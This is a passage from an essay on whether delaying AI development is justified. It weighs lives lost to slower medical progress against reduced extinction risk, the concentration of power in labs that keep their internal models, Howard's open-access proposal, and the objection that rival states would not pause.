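Delaying AI could also delay medical advances that would save lives. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and recalls that a cure for the disease that killed his father arrived only a few years after his father died. If AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, a three-month delay would lead to 2.5 million deaths, and a ten-year delay to 100 million. With about 8 billion people alive, the three-month delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage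 points. The ten-year delay would have to reduce it by more than 1.25 points, a quarter of the 5% risk that the median researcher gave in the 2023 survey.

This makes a short delay easy to justify for anyone who takes the risk seriously, provided developers use the time to make AI safer. A long delay needs much better evidence that it would work. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for both.

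Restraint can also concentrate power. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If the companies keep those models for themselves, a few thousand people will have abilities that nobody else can use or study. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who proposes the reverse. The company with the best model would have to stop using it for frontier research, but everyone else could access it. Howard does not want a slowdown himself and thinks society should open up AI's self-improvement as much as possible.

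The proposal would spread power more widely, but probably would not slow frontier AI development, as Howard claims. A company in second place could use the best model to overtake the leader, and the former leader could then do the same. Wider access would also make it easier for criminals to misuse the model. Outside evaluators and a public record of the government's decisions would reduce secrecy with less danger, but would not give the public the model's benefits.

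The hardest objection to a pause is that some actors would not stop. Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. If only careful developers hold back, the least careful one may end up in the lead. But Amodei also argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, and Mowshowitz agrees. That is a good argument for a delay of a few months. Lifland points out that the American lead is far too short for a slowdown of many years, which would need China's agreement. Even if both governments decided to hold back a type of model, they would have to stop developers elsewhere from publishing one.
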